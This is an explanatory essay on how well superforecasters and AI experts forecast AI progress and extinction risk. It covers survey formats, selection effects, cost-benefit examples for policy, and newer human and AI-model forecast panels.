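Not everyone underestimated AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%. The median was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, but fairly close on most of the other benchmarks. The respondents were presumably following AI closely, and they were forecasting only about a year ahead.

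Superforecasters have sometimes expected faster AI progress than other groups, at least in forecasting. In a February 2026 FRI survey, they predicted that AI would beat superforecasters on FRI's forecasting benchmark in 2028, while experts predicted 2030 and the public 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to calling this "bullish". De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that FRI announced in July that AI was probably on par with skilled human forecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores in the comparison date from 2024.

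Later results strengthen the case that superforecasters underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve, but they are much weaker evidence about whether superforecasters were wrong about extinction risk.

### What 2030 can settle

The next large group of XPT questions is due to be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Others cover the date of the first "advanced AI", US spending on computer research, and how many people in rich countries are in the labour force.

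The Bostrom question could help show which group to believe, mainly if the answer is yes. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because the experts also thought a yes was unlikely. The answer also depends on one philosopher's judgement of what counts as AGI.

Human survival to 2030 will be almost no evidence of which group was right, because both groups were more than 99.9% confident that AI would not cause human extinction by then.

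With more 2030 results, FRI hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over two years also do so over eight, and whether those who do hold different views about extinction. Those results would be better evidence than the first 38 questions, though 2030 is still 70 years before 2100.

### Does it help to understand the other forecasters?

The Forecasting Research Institute could measure intersubjective accuracy, which is how well participants predicted other people's forecasts, without waiting for 2030. In its 2023 announcement, it reported that the participants who did best on this measure gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

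At first sight this favours the superforecasters' lower figures. An experiment gives some support for using such predictions as a sign of skill. Karger's team split 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500 and asked them short-run questions. One group just gave its forecasts, one was paid for accuracy, and one was paid for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid one.

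That experiment worked with questions superforecasters are good at. Predicting their answers is useful only if those answers are informative. Karger points out that someone paid to guess what a random New Yorker thinks about a complicated subject might just say 50%.

People also tend to assume that others think as they do, and this could produce FRI's finding by itself. Suppose the group's median forecast is 1%, and each person's guess at that median is halfway between it and their own forecast. Someone who believes the risk is 2% will guess 1.5%, and someone who believes it is 20% will guess 10.5%. The person at 2% gets the better score, even if the true risk is 20%.

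XPT participants were asked to predict experts' and superforecasters' forecasts separately. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because both groups' medians were low. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, so FRI may largely have observed the same mistake in two ways.

Forecasters with higher intersubjective accuracy, meaning they were better at predicting other people's opinions, gave lower extinction risks. If this skill were a good sign of general forecasting ability, the people with the best short-run scores should probably have given lower risks too, but they didn't. This doesn't refute the idea, because two traits can each correlate with a third without correlating with each other. But it removes the most obvious reason to trust people about extinction because they predict opinions well. Their lower estimates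 are slight evidence that the risk is low, and better evidence that people with unusual views find it hard to judge how unusual those views are.

### Two per cent or one in 30 million?

All this assumes that 0.38% and 3% mean what they seem to mean. FRI's survey of the public raised doubts about that.

FRI recruited 912 college graduates through an online platform and asked them about the same risks. Their median probability of extinction by 2100 was 2% from AI and 5% from any cause. These answers looked sensible enough, since they fell between or close to the medians of the superforecasters and the experts.

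FRI then asked people from the same sample a different question. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It asked them to estimate each risk by filling in X in "1 in X". The median estimate for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower than before. For extinction from any cause, it was 1 in 15 million.

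The public's answers in odds aren't obviously better than its answers in percentages. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters agreed on a risk of about 1 in 25,000 for extinction from natural causes alone, the only risk with a long record. When the public answered in odds, its figure for all causes together was 600 times lower than that. This was probably much too low, even if the percentages were much too high.

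The Forecasting Research Institute also changed two things at once by asking people to answer in odds and showing them a list of rare events. A commenter on its announcement suggested testing these separately by giving some people the rare events as percentages and others a list of fairly common events in odds, such as rolling a five on a die. Without such a test, we can't tell how much of the fall in estimates came from the format and how much from the examples.

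In a follow-up, FRI removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability left. They may have had no idea how small the risk was, or they may have meant only that it was very small. Karger says he isn't sure how to interpret these answers.

He sees the same confusion in an interview with Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. As he recalls, Khan described herself as an optimist about AI extinction and then put the chance at about 15%. Many people who say "very unlikely" probably have no particular number in mind and take one from the question.

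In 2024 Karger said FRI had not yet tried the odds question on experts or superforecasters. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected smaller effects in these groups, because experts already had considered views and superforecasters were used to probabilities. This is plausible, since both groups had given a tiny figure for natural extinction even when answering in percentages.

But a smaller effect could still be large, because the public's median fell by a factor of several hundred thousand. If a change of format lowered the superforecasters' and experts' figures by even a factor of ten, they would be 0.038% and 0.3%. Both estimates of the danger would be much lower, though the experts' would still be eight times the superforecasters'.

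Researchers can find out which format works by asking about rare events with known answers. Karger tried this with the interviewer, Rodriguez, asking how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, then heard the figure for lightning and changed the guess to one in 70,000. The answer is about one in 50,000. In this case, hearing an example of a rare event led to a higher and much more accurate estimate.

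Pavel Atanasov, who works with FRI, was leading a large experiment along these lines. Karger said in 2024 that early results from a few hundred people suggested some ways of asking produce more accurate answers, but he didn't know whether that would hold up. In 2025 FRI still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as "coming soon". *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), a paper about superforecasting and its critics, had already said it was unclear how much superforecasting techniques could improve judgements of rare, high-impact events.

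Even with a good method, distinguishing a 0.38% chance from a 3% chance takes a lot of data. Imagine 100 independent events, each of which the experts put at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%. The chance that none of them happens is about 5% if the experts are right and 68% if the superforecasters are right. A hundred such questions would therefore usually be enough to favour one group, but a handful would not. Human extinction is only one question, and if it happened, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts.

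### Who chose to take part

Karger also points to selection effects in both groups. The experts most worried about extinction may have preferred to work on preventing it rather than spend 50 hours forecasting it. If so, experts as a whole are more worried than the ones in the XPT. Karger doesn't think this is a large problem, because the experts' estimates resemble those in earlier surveys.

By contrast, three superforecasters told him they didn't want to participate because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks weren't real, and they would rather do crosswords or read. Three more low forecasts would barely change a median based on 88 people, but others may have felt the same way and ignored the invitation. The superforecasters who took part could therefore be more worried than superforecasters in general.

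If both effects are real, the XPT understated the disagreement. But the experts' strong links to effective altruism could have raised their median and made the disagreement look larger, and nobody knows which influence was greater.

Karger warns against settling on a figure between the two medians, 0.38% and 3%, because the truth may lie outside that range. Both groups' estimates could be too high if people generally overstate very small probabilities, or too low if their failure to foresee AI progress extends to its dangers. In a small example, the midpoint of the two groups' hydrogen forecasts was $4.00 per kilogram, further from the actual $7.50 than the superforecasters' figure alone.

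## How should a decision-maker use forecasts that differ eightfold?

Governments and funders have to decide how much to spend on AI risk before anyone knows whether 0.38% or 3% is closer to the truth. Karger advised Rodriguez and Harris to work through the decision twice, once with each number. If both numbers lead to the same choice, it hardly matters which group is right. If they lead to different choices, the decision-maker should treat the conclusion as uncertain.

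### An example with a price

Suppose a measure would cut the risk of AI extinction by a tenth in a world of 8 billion people. Using the superforecasters' figure, it would prevent 0.0038 × 0.1 × 8 billion expected deaths, or about 3 million, compared with 24 million using the AI experts' figure. These are averages over possible futures, and in most of them the measure saves nobody because AI wouldn't cause extinction even without it.

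Now suppose the decision-maker will pay up to $100,000 for each expected death prevented, which is low by the standards of rich governments.

| Cost of the measure | Cost per expected death prevented, superforecasters | Cost per expected death prevented, AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $33,000 | $4,200 |
| $1 trillion | $330,000 | $42,000 |

The measure is worth buying at $100 billion whichever group is right, but at $1 trillion it is worth buying only if the AI experts are right.

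It can be easier to start from the price and calculate how high the risk must be to justify it. The threshold is 0.125% for the $100 billion measure and 1.25% for the $1 trillion one. The decision-maker then only has to judge whether the risk is above or below the threshold.

The medians also hide a lot of disagreement within each group. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less and a quarter gave 12% or more. Among superforecasters, a quarter gave 1% or more and a quarter gave practically zero. So at least a quarter of the superforecasters should reject even the $100 billion measure, although their group's median supports it.

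If both groups' figures are far too high, even the cheaper measure isn't worth its cost. After FRI gave members of the public examples of events with known probabilities, their median estimate of the risk was 1 in 30 million. At that risk, the $100 billion measure would prevent about 27 expected deaths, at nearly $4 billion each.

The example leaves out future generations and disasters short of extinction, and its "tenth" is invented. The XPT medians measure the size of the danger, but not how much a policy would reduce it. In a later FRI study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance of a large human-caused epidemic and how particular safeguards would change it.

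Many XPT sceptics expected governments to restrict dangerous AI, so their low forecasts may already assume the sort of measure the decision-maker is considering. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay described a similar problem. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would try to divert it, so extinction is less likely than the appearance of such an asteroid. That lower probability doesn't mean nobody needs to prepare.

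### When the ratio matters

The superforecasters' and AI experts' forecasts of extinction are only 2.6 percentage points apart, but one is eight times the other. Expected loss is probability multiplied by damage, so for the same damage, the expected loss also differs eightfold. Karger contrasts this with forecasts of 50% and 60%, which are ten points apart but change the expected loss by only a fifth.

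Percentage points matter when the aim is to bring a risk below a set limit. Suppose a government wants the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 to be under 5%. If the superforecasters' estimate of about 2% is right, the risk is already low enough, but if the AI experts' estimate of 12% is right, the government must cut it by more than half.

The gaps between superforecasters and experts may matter little to a foundation dividing a fixed budget between AI and nuclear risk. The superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The AI experts' estimate for AI was about six times the nuclear experts' estimate for nuclear war. If money reduces both risks by the same proportion, the foundation should split its budget in much the same way whichever group's forecasts it uses. The eightfold gap over AI matters more for deciding how big the budget should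 be.

### A real case: should science go faster?

Matt Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used XPT forecasts this way in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), which asks whether speeding up science does more good than harm. Faster science makes people healthier and richer sooner, but it also enables many more people to engineer deadly viruses sooner. If a defence, perhaps from AI companies, would arrive at the same time either way, faster science leaves the world exposed for more years.

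Clancy's model covers biological dangers but not those from AI itself, because the big AI companies drive AI progress largely outside academic science. The relevant XPT question was whether, by 2100, an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters' median probability was 4%, and the domain experts' was 10.25%.

Clancy used the XPT answers to estimate the annual danger each group expected. The gap between the groups was wider for the more severe outcome. The experts' estimates were 20 times the superforecasters' for annual deaths and 140 times for annual extinction risk.

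If extinction is excluded, the benefits of faster science outweigh the harm under both groups' forecasts. The harm would outweigh the benefits only if new dangers killed an additional 0.15% or so of people each year, which is about 12 million deaths at today's population. Both groups' forecasts were well below that.

When the model includes extinction, its conclusion depends on which group's forecasts are used. With the experts' forecasts, one version of the model implies that faster science is a mistake for anyone who values humanity's future at more than 100 years of present-day welfare. The threshold is much higher with the superforecasters' forecasts. It would be about 14,000 years if it rose in inverse proportion to the risk, but the full model may not follow that rule.

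Someone who cares mainly about the next few decades can therefore support faster science whichever forecast is right, while someone who thinks millions of good years are at stake should hesitate to do so in both cases. The dispute between forecasters matters most to people whose views fall between these two. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

### Can people agree on policy without agreeing on risk?

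Karger argues that people debating AI policy already assume the risk is big enough to matter, but seldom say how big. Published forecasts give them a common starting point, even if the superforecasters and the experts are both wrong. The main danger, which Narayanan and Kapoor warn about, is that later forecasters may simply adjust the XPT medians a little, particularly if FRI pays them to predict each other's answers.

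*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives an encouraging example of explicit modelling. Oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and government agencies in California had argued for decades over what to do with old offshore oil platforms. After analysts introduced a model of the options, 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on a plan, which became law. But they were choosing among fairly well-understood options, and didn't have to agree on the probability of something that had never happened.

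Karger also wonders whether FRI has been focusing on the wrong disagreement. He suggests that superforecasters and experts might both support a policy such as legal liability for AI, despite their different forecasts.

Some evidence for this comes from Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025. *AI 2027* argues that AI may transform the world within a decade. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts a gradual change more like the spread of electricity. Yet both sides supported independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, and both opposed giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems.

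This was a handful of people looking for common ground, and they left out some of the most expensive choices, such as restricting AI development, which Narayanan and Kapoor oppose. *AI preparedness*, from the European think tank CFG, similarly lists twenty policies that its researchers judged useful in all five of their AI scenarios. Given the arithmetic above, we should expect agreement on cheap measures, but there is much less reason to expect it on measures that cost a trillion dollars or stop a line of research.

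### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't use probabilities of AI extinction at all. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. Car insurers can estimate risk from past accidents, and astronomers can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics. Forecasters of AI extinction have no comparable record or theory. Narayanan and Kapoor call the XPT the best-executed exercise of its kind, but say the participants' explanations were mostly speculation.

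They also argue that a good record on ordinary questions can't reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never forecasts below 1%. They answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that the better forecaster scores higher. Under a squared-error rule, it would take around a trillion.

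These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred. A rough calculation suggests that one or two thousand questions would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones and all were about events with true probabilities below 1%. Researchers could run such a test, so exaggeration of small risks is detectable in principle. But the questions would have to be about things like lightning deaths, and skill at forecasting those might not carry over to AI.

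Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that when nobody knows the risk, policies should also work well if it is high, and nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. This reply is strong because a government that accepts only policies worth having at negligible risk is, in practice, acting as if the risk were negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. This seems reasonable for a ban on open AI models, but less so for research funding, which restricts nobody.

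The economist and columnist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that swapping probabilities of doom is a good way to start a policy conversation. He gives the example of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfect and still not have helped, because the company didn't ask whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government can't tell from a 3% estimate what to prevent. Harford also worries that AI distracts people from pandemics and nuclear war.

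The XPT partly addresses both complaints, because participants gave reasons as well as numbers and forecast AI alongside those other dangers. Karger concedes that officials find it hard to act on a bare number from people recruited online, and easier to trust analysts who can explain what drives the risk. He says there is less evidence that such judgement-based forecasts are useful than there is for weather forecasts, or for the retail sales index he helps produce at the Chicago Fed.

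*We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. This would be a more official way to get estimates. It could work for disasters that insurers would survive, but not for extinction.

### Should a worried reader become less worried?

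In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Scott Alexander treated the tournament as a challenge to his own beliefs and asked whether someone may still disagree after seeing the combined forecasts of experts and superforecasters. He distinguished updating on the "inside view", where people consider the new arguments and see whether their estimate has changed, from updating on the "outside view", where they weight each side's estimate by how likely that side is to be right. On the outside view, someone who puts the risk at 30% and gives equal weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% should move to about 15%.

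The arithmetic is easy, but it doesn't justify weighting the estimates equally. It also risks double counting if everyone does it. If ten commentators each move halfway to the superforecasters' median, and an official then averages all ten with the superforecasters, the official will have counted the superforecasters far more than once. Alexander considered a compromise in which people generally act on the outside view but keep their inside-view estimate intact. This is sensible for a government taking advice, which should ask advisers what they thought before they deferred to anyone.

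### Newer forecasts, from people and from AI models

FRI now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year project surveying AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In May and June 2026, FRI asked the panel about an "AI-related catastrophe", in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years. The XPT used nearly the same definition, which doesn't require extinction. The LEAP experts' median forecast was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. In the XPT, the medians for 2100 were 12% for AI experts and 2.13% for superforecasters. LEAP has different experts, so their lower figure doesn't show that anyone became less worried.

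Other surveys use much looser definitions. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), 272 experts gave a one-in-five chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm within five years. Such mass harm could kill millions, while LEAP's definition of catastrophe requires more than 800 million deaths.

LEAP also includes separate forecasts for different rates of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. A government could base its spending on the lower figure for now and plan to spend more if progress is fast.

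The superforecasters thought smaller AI disasters were slightly more likely than the experts did. They gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the experts gave 62%. If preventing such events is enough to justify a safety measure, a decision-maker can adopt it without settling who is right about extinction.

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. Each week, four leading models search the web, read sources and give probabilities with short explanations (FRI, 2026). FRI takes the median and presents it as a supplement to human forecasts. AIRO defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, with AI as the immediate cause.

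The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports a median forecast at launch of 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The four models' forecasts for 2050 varied fivefold, from 1.5% to 7.5%. The 12.3% is close to the XPT experts' 12%, but it isn't clearly independent support, because models that search the web may well find the XPT's results.

AI models now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions. Nobody has shown that this skill carries over to unprecedented disasters, and early results on other unusual questions are mixed. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, FRI found AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Experts Alexander spoke to thought AI had improved but was still behind the best superforecasters. AI progress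 is also hard to forecast. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one within months.

Decision-makers choosing a policy also need to forecast its effects, which is even harder. Governments might pass strict AI laws mainly in futures where AI already looks dangerous. Catastrophe could then be more likely in futures with strict laws than in those without, even if the laws reduce the risk. Alexander says FRI is studying this problem with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.
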